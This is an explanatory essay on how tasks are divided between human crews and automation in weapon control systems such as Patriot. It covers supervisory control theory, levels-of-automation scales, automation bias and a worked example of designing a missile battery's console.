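# Dividing Tasks Between Operators and Automation in Weapon Control Interfaces

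## What it means to supervise a weapon through a computer

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to people, which go to machines and which the two share. In weapon control, those tasks range from searching the sky with radar to giving the order to fire. The people who share them with a computer include air defence crews, remote operators of armed drones, and naval controllers who can send a cruise missile to a new target while it flies. Designers decide how much of the work the computer will do, often years before anyone fights with the system, and their choice shapes what the crew can see and do. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, who did design work on the interface for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile, argued that recognising where not to automate matters at least as much as finding tasks the computer can take over.

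Air defence has the longest history of sharing tasks between operators and automation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear, fired at whatever threatened them and hardly coordinated with the next battery. Long-range bombers and costly missiles ended that in the mid-1950s. An army that plans to fire only one or two missiles at each attacker has to choose which unit fires and keep its own fighters out of the way. Computers first carried orders and status reports between units, and later recommended which unit should take which target. With Patriot, a US Army missile system of the early 1980s, some of the decision-making logic moved into the weapon itself, and the operator went from dealing with one threat after another to managing a pool of missiles.

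### One engagement, step by step

A surface-to-air missile battery such as Patriot has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches screens. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems, sets out the cycle from detection to intercept. At every point in that cycle, a designer can choose how to divide the work between the crew and the computer.

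The radar detects an object, and the computer turns the radar returns into a track, a record of the object's successive positions. The computer tracks more objects than a person could follow. The crew contributes to detection earlier, when they decide where to place the radar and which way to point it.

Classification determines whether an object is an airliner, a fighter, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. A computer can compare the object's speed, height and path with stored profiles almost instantly. A person is slower but may suspect that a track doesn't correspond to a real object. Radars operating close together can put false targets on the screen. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe this fault in the Patriot missile system.

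Identification determines whose aircraft it is. An automatic radio query to the aircraft's transponder may be enough, and software can check whether the track keeps to an agreed air corridor. But transponders fail, and radar doesn't show some relevant information, such as that a friendly patrol is due back or that headquarters has just telephoned about a stray airliner. In Hawley's cycle, people are responsible for applying this outside information and context. Patriot has an automatic and a manual setting for identification and another two settings for firing, so such a battery has a separate level of automation for each task.

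If the object is hostile, the battery has to work out where it is heading, when it will arrive and which launcher should engage it. Computers are good at doing this arithmetic under time pressure. The crew may still want to change the computer's order of targets, perhaps because they know that one of the threatened places is empty.

The next step is deciding whether to fire under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may use force. In approval mode, which Patriot crews call semi-automatic, the missile launches only if the operator agrees. In veto mode, which they call automatic, the computer launches the missile unless the operator stops it in time. The two modes differ most when the operator is distracted, unsure or still on the telephone and does nothing, because inaction prevents a launch in approval mode but allows one in veto mode.

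The computer launches and guides the missile. The operator's one remaining control is to abort it in flight, which is useful only if new information arrives during those few moments. Afterwards, the crew or the computer checks whether the target is still there and decides whether to shoot again.

How much of the work an operator can share depends on the target as well as on the designer. Hawley considers the engagement of a ballistic missile too complex and too short for direct human participation, but he judges the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft in a crowded and ambiguous sky. The same crew may need to use both divisions of labour at the same console in a single afternoon.

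### Two computers and five jobs

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer carries out the moment-to-moment control. Hawley and colleagues trace the theory to Thomas Sheridan's interest in spacecraft. A signal to a distant craft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it directly. Sheridan proposed dividing the control intelligence between the ground and the vehicle. Remotely operated submersibles raised similar questions, and Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) introduced the ten-level scale of automation that designers still cite.

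The term "supervisory control" comes from management. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to a supervisor who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved.

Sheridan's model of supervisory control has two kinds of computer. The human-interactive computer accepts the operator's commands, shows the state of the system and may offer advice. The task-interactive computer runs the sensors and machinery from second to second. The operator normally deals only with the human-interactive computer. In a missile battery, the human-interactive computer is roughly the console, while the programs that steer the radar beam and guide the missile are task-interactive. One operator at one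 console can oversee many task-interactive computers, and so can supervise several missiles at once.

Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish two senses of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer acts on fresh information from its own sensors, with only blanket authorisation from its supervisor. In the looser sense, it only condenses data for display or expands a command into detailed steps. Because the operator sees and acts only through the computer, the two cases can look the same, and the operator may not know which one applies. That uncertainty is troubling when the system controls a weapon.

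The operator has five roles. Planning means choosing the system's goals and strategy; for an air defence crew, this includes deciding which sites to protect and what to treat as hostile. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means entering the plan into the computer as settings and commands. While the system runs, the operator monitors it, dividing attention among the displays and making small corrections. If something goes wrong, the operator intervenes by giving new instructions or taking direct control. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time.

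These roles repeat at different speeds. Monitoring repeats on its own in a short cycle. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, since the computer now needs a new goal, and learning leads back to planning at long intervals. People have already made many of the decisions by the time an operator intervenes, although arguments about weapons tend to focus on that moment. If a crew has told the computer to classify any track above a certain speed on a certain heading as a missile, that setting may affect the outcome more than anything the operator does in the final seconds.

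### In the loop and on the loop

Hawley describes human control as a continuum. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. With a human in the loop, the machine assists, but people keep key functions and make all or most of the decisions. With a human on the loop, the machine runs every aspect of the operation while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary. Hawley uses "autonomy" to mean that nobody can guide the system or intervene once it is running. By these definitions, the operator is in the loop in approval mode and on the loop in veto mode.

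Hawley treats "on the loop" and "supervisory control" as synonyms. Sheridan's idea of supervisory control is broader and also covers an operator who must approve every launch, since that operator still works through a computer that handles the detail. Cummings and colleagues likewise discuss both of Patriot's modes as supervisory control. The broader sense is more useful for studying design, because a crew can switch from approving launches to vetoing them by changing one setting, while the screens, people and missiles stay the same.

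US government definitions divide the continuum differently. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator action. This definition explicitly includes weapons under an operator's supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) distinguishes full autonomy, with a human "out of the loop", from supervised weapons, whose operators are "on the loop" and can monitor and halt an engagement. A battery in veto mode is therefore an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition and a supervised one by Hawley's. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.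 It is safer for designers to ask what happens in each task if the operator does nothing than to rely on the term.

### How the interface fixes the operator's share

A person in a control station does not see the target directly. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the interface is a remote operator's only sensory connection to the machine. The operator also uses the interface to monitor, override or shut down the system. Even when an order reserves a decision for a human, the screen and controls limit how much of that decision the human can make.

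Designers sometimes change the division of tasks between operators and automation because operators want it. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission needed it without attending to the aircraft. The design work then focused on interfaces with no direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. This moved a task from the operator to the automation through the design of the interface, though few people would object to the change.

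Cummings and colleagues compare two displays for matching missiles to missions, a task closer to the use of force. One gives the operator detailed information on what each missile can do and what each mission requires, and the computer does only some low-level filtering. The other presents the information graphically, and a search algorithm narrows the options. The graphical display is only one step higher on the ten-step scale, at level 3 rather than level 2. Yet its operator chooses only from the options that the algorithm has kept, using criteria its programmer picked for the filtering. Military personnel who commented on both displays generally found that the detailed one required too much work, but they also felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely.

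A computer can take over part of a decision well before it has any authority to act. An operator cannot weigh a fact that the screen omits. A recommendation also shifts some control to the computer, though this is harder to notice, because an operator who rejects it needs a reason and the time to find one. If the computer will fire unless the operator stops it, responding too slowly has the same effect as approving the shot.

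Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a supervisor's display to provide all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It should also call attention to failures and suggest courses of action, or at least show where each would lead. This advice is sensible but difficult to apply, because somebody has to judge in advance which information to leave out. Puscas reports that many specialists in cognitive engineering doubt that a clean display can make a complex system manageable, because the complexity remains and the operator simply loses sight of it. Overcomplicated displays can also mislead operators. Puscas writes that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, such a display had given the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

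Drawing on research into human–robot teamwork, Puscas tests an interface by whether the operator can observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does. Draft US legislation now includes similar demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up in June 2026 would require human supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that enable manual control, and adequate monitoring data for controllers. Many of these are requirements for the interface. The bill also keeps the Pentagon's older requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition.

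### Terms for what goes wrong

An algorithm is brittle when it fails in situations its designers did not plan for. Hawley calls engagement software brittle when it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations. The operator has to handle those situations instead, and needs time and expertise to do so.

An operator supervising a weapon through a computer needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A commander who has it sees the enemy aircraft on the display, understands how they affect the mission, and can predict where they are likely to attack. An operator who has only been watching an automatic process may no longer understand the situation by the time the process fails.

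Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to overlook, or not look for, evidence against it. Unlike lost awareness, it can occur even when that evidence is plainly visible on the next screen.

Skill loss happens more slowly, as people who rarely perform a task by hand get worse at it. They may then have to take it over at a critical moment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Hawley and colleagues summarise, suspected that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run the process manually, and wondered where the next generation of supervisors would acquire those skills.

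## General rules for dividing tasks between people and machines

The tasks a designer leaves to operators partly determine how much awareness and skill they keep. Written advice on that choice goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. Researchers have since proposed several competing rules, which Hawley and colleagues reviewed in 2005 for the people who design and command US Army air defences.

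### Comparing people with machines

Fitts and nine co-authors drew up a list of 11 abilities. They judged people better at detecting very faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers took from the list a simple rule that each task should go to whichever performs it better. Under this rule, a missile battery's computer would update the tracks and calculate intercept points, while the crew would decide whether an odd-looking track was a real aircraft.

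The rule is easy to understand and gives a definite answer, which helps explain why it lasted. Older and colleagues found in 1997 that Fitts's list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. Fitts himself had criticized the approach in 1962, writing that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list.

Lists of what people and machines do best can become outdated as machines improve. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee what engineers would build. In a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Yet Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply Fitts's list to a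 future warship with a very small crew and find it "remarkably relevant". Both views are reasonable, because some entries have become outdated faster than others. Radar processors now pick faint signals out of noise, whereas judgement has remained a human strength for longer. A weapon may stay in service for decades, so a comparison that was right when the designer made it can be wrong for much of the weapon's life.

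In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines, though he accepted that the facts in such lists were correct. He argued that an engineer can make the comparison only by describing the person's work in a machine's terms. Once someone has described a task that precisely, an engineer can generally build a machine that does it better, so engineers who keep making the comparison end up designing the person out of the system. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary and to ask how they could do a task together.

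A designer who applies Fitts's rule to aircraft identification asks whether the crew or the computer does it better, and the computer probably wins on speed and consistency. Jordan would instead have the designer ask how the crew can add what they know, such as the return time of a friendly patrol, to what the computer has found. This is closer to how the job works, but it leaves a lot to settle, including whose answer stands when the two disagree and how the crew enters information that headquarters has just given them by telephone. Complementarity is a sound aim, but a designer can't derive a specification from it. Hawley and colleagues see little sign that Jordan's ideas changed practice at the time.

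### Leftover tasks

Alphonse Chapanis, one of Fitts's co-authors in 1951, is usually credited with the blunter advice, which appeared in 1970, to let the machine do whatever it can. Hawley and colleagues give two common justifications. Making a machine more reliable costs less than making a person more reliable, and many systems perform better overall when machines do most of the work. The case for automation is hard to reject in ballistic missile defense, where crews have almost no time to act.

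The problem with this advice is that it leaves the operator with whatever was too difficult or too expensive to automate. Kantowitz and Sorkin (1987), as summarised by Hawley and colleagues, call the result an unreasonable set of tasks if it doesn't match what people can do or isn't coherent.

A mismatch can mean too much work or too little. Designers usually check for overload first, although underload can be more troublesome. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some designers respond by making operators keep a log, but an operator can write down a reading without thinking about what it means. The problem is extreme at the US Missile Defense Agency, where control room operators may never use the real controls in earnest. Dickerson and colleagues report that these operators therefore train on an identical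 system to stay ready.

An incoherent set of tasks is harder to spot. Suppose that an army automates everything it can afford to in a missile battery. The crew might still have to take calls from headquarters, classify tracks that the computer cannot, restart equipment after a fault and press a button to approve a launch. None of these tasks is especially hard on its own, but someone who hasn't been following the tracks has little basis for classifying an unusual one or approving a launch. Operators rely on a mental model of how the system works and how their actions affect it. Hawley and colleagues argue that a fragmented job makes such a model difficult or even impossible to form.

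Frizell and Weir show how easily a designer can create a monitoring job without meaning to. They imagine a team leader with several operators, each controlling one part of a larger task with some help from a computer. To save crew, the designer fully automates two of the operators' jobs and assigns one person to watch both systems. Monitoring is among the worst uses of human ability, and this operator is now, in their words, "excluded from the process, but not from the larger task".

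On a warship, the automation is most likely to hand back control after battle damage. The operator then takes over a situation too complicated for the automation to handle, without having followed it and perhaps without recent practice. The task may not even be the operator's main duty. Frizell and Weir add that the operator may first have to spend time finding out where help is needed.

Fitts and his co-authors knew about this danger and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed. They wrote that a controller needs an adequate picture of the traffic at the moment of an emergency and for a short time before it. They wanted operators to have active roles and suggested that machines should monitor people. Later designers adopted the list more readily than the warnings. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued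 that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them.

The best argument against automating a weapon control task simply because a machine can do it is that the designer may judge every task correctly and still leave the operator with a job that nobody can do well. The tasks kept for the operator must include some ordinary, manageable work, because doing it keeps the operator informed enough to handle the exceptional case.

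### Decisions made before the analysis begins

All these rules assume a designer who is free to choose. Robert Bailey, writing in the early 1980s, thought that real projects were messier, and he described four outcomes. Management has already given some functions to the machine. System requirements settle others. A systematic procedure can allocate a third group, and the designer cannot yet allocate the rest. Applied to weapons, the outcomes might look like this:

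| Outcome | Example from weapon control | Who does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by management | Steering the radar beam, because the army has chosen a radar with its own control software | Computer |
| Fixed by requirements | Calculating an intercept point within seconds | Computer |
| Fixed by requirements | Consenting to the launch of a nuclear missile | Person |
| Allocated by procedure | Putting hostile tracks in order of urgency | Either, or both together |
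| Not yet allocable | Identifying an aircraft | Undecided until the designer divides the task |

Identification belongs in the last row because it consists of several tasks. Once the designer separates them, the computer can do the transponder query and the corridor check, and the crew can weigh the outside information. The decision to fire a conventional missile is harder to assign. If Hawley is right, requirements assign it to the computer for ballistic missiles and to the crew for aircraft.

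Kantowitz and Sorkin thought that lists like Fitts's worked better after designers had set aside everything that management or the requirements had already fixed. This gives the lists a smaller role than they have in the many textbooks that present them as the starting point. It also matters for Cummings and Guerlain's claim, because a designer may recognise that a task should stay with the operator but find that management gave it to the machine years earlier, perhaps without any systematic analysis.

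Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, give a military example of allocation by procedure. They wanted to design for a job that did not yet exist, supervising several unmanned vehicles and missions at once. They interviewed 27 experts on current unmanned systems. Six of the experts helped check and revise a matrix of the roles and core tasks in running a mission. Thirteen from a drone manufacturer then helped specify who did each task at the time and who should do it in future. In a further stage, the researchers worked out what information people and automation would need to exchange during some detection tasks.

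Cook and Smallman asked the experts what they expected of future automation rather than which displays they liked, because earlier research had shown the limits of users' intuitions about displays. They also criticised automating as much as possible, because it defines the human role by what is left over rather than by what people do well. Their procedure starts from the whole job, which makes an incoherent set of tasks easier to notice. Its weakness is that the allocation depends on experts' forecasts of what the automation will be able to do, which can be wrong.

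### Skills, rules and knowledge

Another way to divide the work is by the kind of thinking it needs. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control once a person has decided to act, as when a practised operator types commands into a console. In rule-based behaviour, the person consciously follows a stored rule learned from experience, training or earlier problem-solving, as when an operator checks a track against a list of criteria for hostile aircraft. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, and the person has to reason from goals and an understanding of the situation. The kind of behaviour a task requires can change with experience, so a procedure that a new crew member follows step by step may need no conscious attention from a veteran.

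Hawley and colleagues turned this into an allocation for air defence. Either the computer or the operator can do skill-based work, but any that the operator keeps should be as simple and error-proof as possible, such as a mouse click instead of a long series of keystrokes. Knowledge-based work stays with the operator. The real design problem is how to split rule-based work between the two. When a Patriot crew changes from semi-automatic to automatic firing, it changes that split while the system is running.

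This scheme protects the tasks in which people contribute most and shows where the hard choices are. Its reservation of knowledge-based work for people is open to revision, because Hawley and colleagues based it partly on the technology of the time. They quoted a 1997 remark by Parasuraman and Riley that automating such functions "remains rare".

A more lasting difficulty is that situations do not come labelled with the kind of behaviour they require. For example, the computer may classify a track by a rule that fits almost every case but not this one. The problem is then knowledge-based and in principle belongs to the operator, but the operator has to notice that the rule has failed, even though the computer may be showing its classification with high confidence. Noticing this requires some familiarity with the rule-based work that the designer automated. The three kinds of behaviour are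 therefore more useful for planning an interface than for strictly dividing tasks between the operator and the computer.

Hawley and colleagues also match the computer's help to the kind of behaviour. For skill-based behaviour, the operator may need a demonstration of how to enter a command. For rule-based behaviour, the computer can show which rule applies. For knowledge-based behaviour, it can provide a tool, such as a mission-planning program, that the operator uses to develop a solution. Operators can therefore get a great deal of help with difficult decisions that they still make themselves.

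Hawley and colleagues also take from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) the principle that people should stay actively involved, even if the system then performs somewhat worse than full automation could in theory. Chapanis's rule does not allow for this loss of performance.

### The work of coordinating

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the question of who does what and thought it more pressing to ask how to make people and machines get along together. "MABA-MABA" abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that allocating tasks by listing what each does better assumes a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. In their view, automation qualitatively changes the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

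When a computer takes over the classification of tracks, the crew has one job fewer on a task chart, but its members now have to check the computer's classifications, learn which kinds of object it gets wrong, and decide when to overrule it or switch it off. This work didn't exist before, so it wasn't on the list of tasks that the designer divided.

Dekker and Woods are right that a list of separate tasks misses the extra work created by dividing them between people and machines. Designers still have to allocate functions, because the software will either classify tracks or leave that to the operator. But the criticism is a good reason to examine every proposed division for the extra work it causes.

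In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) separate taskwork, which is everything the team must do to achieve its goals, from teamwork, which is the coordination that a particular division of the taskwork makes necessary. Each new division of the same taskwork brings different teamwork. They give five requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for one best allocation.

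The most basic rule is that each person or machine must be able to do every task it is given. Feigh and Pritchett complain that designers often hold machines to a lower standard than people, because they ask only whether the machine can do the task under expected conditions. Someone else remains responsible for the outcome when conditions are unexpected.

Each person or machine must also be able to do all its assigned tasks together. Average workload is a poor measure of this because automation often lowers the average while adding sudden peaks. Feigh and Pritchett compare this to staffing a fire station for emergencies rather than quiet days. A battery crew with almost nothing to do for a week may then have to reclassify tracks, answer headquarters and approve launches in the same minute.

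The third requirement is that the allocation should need only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Automation can interrupt people at bad moments because it is poor at detecting whether they are busy. The allocation must also suit how the work unfolds over time. In Feigh and Pritchett's example, a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Pitch and speed are physically linked, so the pilot has to correct the pitch each time the throttle changes the speed. A similar conflict could arise in a missile battery if the crew chose the order of targets while the computer chose the launchers, since a missile fired at one target is no longer available for the next.

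Designers should decide early and deliberately how to divide tasks between the crew and the automation. If they discover a bad division only after they have built the software and displays, changing it can be so expensive that the organisation tries to fix the problem with procedures and training instead. The crew then has to compensate for the design fault for as long as the system is in service.

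These requirements are more useful for rejecting a bad allocation than for producing a good one. They can also conflict. Pritchett and Feigh (2013), in *Human-Centered Automation*, conclude that no single design can maximise every desirable attribute. For instance, regular active work helps the crew follow the battle but adds to their load when an attack begins. Many such effects don't show up on a chart of who does what, so testing for them takes a simulation or a real exercise.

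### Methods and military standards today

Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 sources published since 1983 and kept 123. About 39% of these described qualitative methods, which set out criteria for different allocations without measuring anything. Another 27% mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, and 24% were quantitative, often using models or simulators to estimate workload and performance. The rest did not fit any category. The reviewers found no meaningful relation between the type of method and its year of publication.

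Few of the papers named Fitts's list, although its influence was easy to see. The papers tended to give detection and routine work to machines and decisions to people, especially where the stakes were high. They warned against automating every task that could be automated, and mostly favoured approval or veto mode over anything more automatic. Where they discussed keeping people in the loop, they preferred a division that could change during operation to a fixed one.

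Applying this agreement to weapons requires some caution. The reviewers were choosing methods for nuclear plants. Like weapon operators, plant operators spend long periods monitoring and must be ready for rare emergencies, but nobody is trying to deceive their sensors. The reviewers left out the driving literature as too different from running a reactor. They also skipped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results and relied on reference lists to find what they had missed. Above all, they counted publications, which show what researchers propose rather than what weapon manufacturers do.

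*MIL-STD-46855A* (US Department of Defense, 2011), which remains active, sets human engineering requirements for military contractors. Contractors must first analyse the information and decisions that a mission needs without assuming any particular level of human involvement. They then estimate the workload, accuracy, speed and delays of operators, make comparable estimates for the equipment, and use both to make a first allocation. This is close to Fitts's comparison, but with numbers instead of general statements. Trade-off studies then determine which functions go to hardware, software or people.

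The standard goes further than Fitts's rule. Contractors must consider the risk that a wrongly allocated function poses to the mission, and whether training or better equipment could improve performance. If they reuse an existing system, they must check that its built-in allocation is consistent with the rest of the design, which partly addresses Bailey's point about decisions made in advance. They must also compare the time each task takes with the time available and look for tasks that coincide. For a critical task, they list the information the operator needs, the information the operator will have, and the possible decisions and actions.

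A contractor who did all this thoroughly would catch many of the faults that Feigh and Pritchett describe. The standard also calls for enough decision support to minimise how often people decide under uncertainty or time pressure. In a weapon, this can encourage designers to use computer recommendations, which bring the risk of automation bias. A companion standard, listed as current in Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), gives general design criteria for military equipment.

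*MIL-STD-46855A* does not apply automatically. According to its notes, it is meant to be cited in contracts, and the buyer may invoke all of it or only selected parts. How carefully a manufacturer divides the tasks in a new weapon therefore depends partly on what the buyer wrote into the statement of work.

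## Levels-of-automation scales and their critics

A contract that divides work between a crew and a computer has to specify how much the computer will do. Designers usually describe this in terms taken from a levels-of-automation scale. The best known is the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea vehicles. Their original table filled three pages, but most designers know a condensed version with one line per level. The table below paraphrases the condensed version, using examples from one job, matching a launcher to a hostile track and firing.

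| Level | What the computer does | Example at a missile console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator studies the tracks, picks a target and a launcher, and fires |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The console lists every launcher that can reach each target |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The console shows the three best pairings of launcher and target |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The console highlights one pairing, which the operator can enter and fire |
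| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The console proposes a shot and launches when the operator presses "engage" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The console counts down ten seconds and launches unless the operator presses "hold" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The battery launches, and a message reports the shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The battery launches, and the operator can find the shot in a log |
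| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The battery launches, and the console reports only the shots that miss |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The battery fires, reports nothing and accepts no commands |

### What changes from level to level

At levels 1 through 4, the operator must set up the shot before any missile launches. At level 1, the operator also has to think of the options. At level 2, the automation lists them all and the operator only has to compare them, though the list may be too long to read during an attack. At level 3, the automation shortens the list, and the operator may never learn that a better option existed. At level 4, the automation proposes a single option, and an operator under time pressure may accept it without considering any alternative.

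At level 5, approval mode, the computer also carries out the choice once the operator approves it with a single keypress. An operator at level 4 enters the target and launcher by hand and may notice a mistake while doing so, but approval mode removes that step.

At level 6, veto mode, the designer also has to decide how long the computer waits before acting, which the scale doesn't specify. A two-second countdown gives the operator barely more control than level 7, but a two-minute countdown may leave more time to think than an approval that headquarters expects within five seconds.

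From level 7 upward the operator can't prevent the launch, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. This still matters with a missile, because an operator who hears of a launch at once may be able to abort the missile in flight or hold back the next one. At level 8 the operator must suspect that something has happened before asking about it. At level 9 a programmer has decided, perhaps years earlier, which events are worth reporting. At level 10 the operator has no part in the engagement.

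The scale therefore measures different things at different levels: first the number of options offered, then the authority to act, then the duty to report. It also leaves out detecting and identifying the aircraft, which a person or machine has already done by the time there are options to choose from.

### Four stages, each with its own level

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages. Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. Information analysis means combining the data and projecting what will happen next. Decision selection means choosing among possible actions, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so the level can differ from stage to stage within one system.

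The ten-step scale fits the decision stage best. For the earlier stages, the designer has to consider what the computer does to the data. A console that highlights fast tracks automates acquisition a little, but one that hides slow tracks automates it much more because the operator no longer sees everything the radar has found.

The model comes with a design procedure. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then checks whether it would give operators too much or too little work, reduce their situation awareness, or erode skills they may need later. The designer also checks whether operators could become complacent, which means that they stop checking a machine because it has usually been right. The next step is to consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the proposal fails any of these checks, the designer changes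 the level and tests again.

Parasuraman and colleagues presented the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate, but in practice it works more like a good checklist. It doesn't let designers calculate how much loss of awareness to accept for a given reduction in workload, so two careful designers could follow the procedure and end up with different systems.

### An invented battery, stage by stage

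Suppose a battery with one radar, four launchers and a crew of two protects a naval port beside a civil airport from cruise missiles and small drones. The radar picks up a low-flying cruise missile 30 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 120 seconds. Tracking and classification take 20 seconds, and the interceptor must launch at least 40 seconds before the missile would arrive. That leaves 60 seconds for a decision.

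For information acquisition, the designer proposes that the computer steer the radar and delete every track slower than 30 metres a second, since most of these are birds. This reduces the crew's workload but also their situation awareness, because some small drones fly that slowly and the crew would never see them. The designer keeps the automatic steering but has the console dim slow tracks instead of deleting them. Mistaking a drone for a bird then does less harm, because the drone is still on the screen.

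For information analysis, the computer could merge speed, height, heading and transponder reply into one threat score. A crew that sees only the score can't tell whether a track is diving at the port or just has a silent transponder. After a few weeks of correct scores, they would probably stop asking what produced them. The designer therefore puts the inputs beside the score. The crew also classify some tracks themselves on quiet days, before the console shows the computer's answer, to keep up their skills.

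If 500 civil flights pass each day and the computer classifies 99% of them correctly, it mislabels about five a day. A crew can tolerate that error rate in a score that they check, but it would be intolerable if the score could trigger a launch.

Decision selection needs the most revision. The designer starts with approval mode and allows ten seconds for each shot. This is ample for one missile, but if eight arrive together, the crew need 80 seconds and have 60. Veto mode would remove the delay, but a mislabelled airliner would then be safe only if somebody noticed the error during the countdown. The designer instead lets the crew approve several similar tracks with one command.

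A single mistake can now launch several interceptors, so the designer limits groups to tracks that fly below 300 metres, exceed 200 metres a second and give no transponder reply. Airliners near a runway fly much slower than this limit. But a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet all three conditions, so the designer also bars any track on a return route from joining a group. If six of the eight missiles form a group, the crew can spend 20 seconds checking the group and ten seconds on each of the other two missiles, for a total of 40 seconds.

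The choice is easier for action implementation. People learn little about the battle by aiming a launcher, and the computer does it reliably, so the designer automates nearly all of it. The crew keep an abort key, and the console reports every launch immediately because they can't use the key unless they know a missile is in the air.

In the finished battery, acquisition and action are highly automated, analysis is partly automated, and decision is at level 5. The design depended on figures, such as ten seconds for an approval, that did not come from the model. A real designer would have to get them from trials with crews.

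### Endsley and Kaber's scale, and one made for weapons

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, focused on the middle of the range, where a computer does much of the work but the operator stays involved enough to keep situation awareness. Their scale also has ten levels, each defined by who monitors the system, generates options, selects one and implements it. At the level they call decision support, for example, the computer offers options, the person chooses one of these or their own, and the computer carries it out. Sheridan and Verplank's condensed scale has no separate level for that combination.

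Mica Endsley later reduced the levels to five. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists them, from least to most automated, as manual control, help with implementation, help with decisions, supervisory control and full autonomy. The designer sets a level for each function, such as targeting or combining sensor data, and the level can change during the task. Endsley uses "supervisory control" for only one level, a narrower meaning than Sheridan's.

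Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made a scale for a different purpose. He wanted to tell governments which kinds of control over weapons are acceptable (Sharkey 2018, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*). The middle column below shows roughly where his levels fall on the ten-step scale.

| Sharkey's level | Nearest ten-step level | Sharkey's verdict |
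|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2. The program lists targets and a person chooses | 2 or 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3. The program selects a target and a person must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4. The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5. The program selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

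Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions readily and overlook missing evidence. Sharkey argues that a computer encourages automatic thinking when it offers a single proposal, and cites an experiment by Cummings with a Tomahawk interface in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He also worries about lists of targets ranked by the computer, because people may simply take the first.

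This objection is strong when an approval takes a few seconds, but less convincing as a rule for every approval. Sharkey also lists conditions for meaningful control, including awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, active thought and a means of stopping the attack. These conditions are a better guide than his level numbers. An officer who studies a proposed target for twenty minutes with live video could meet all of them at level 3, while someone who gets five seconds to pick from a list at level 2 would meet hardly any.

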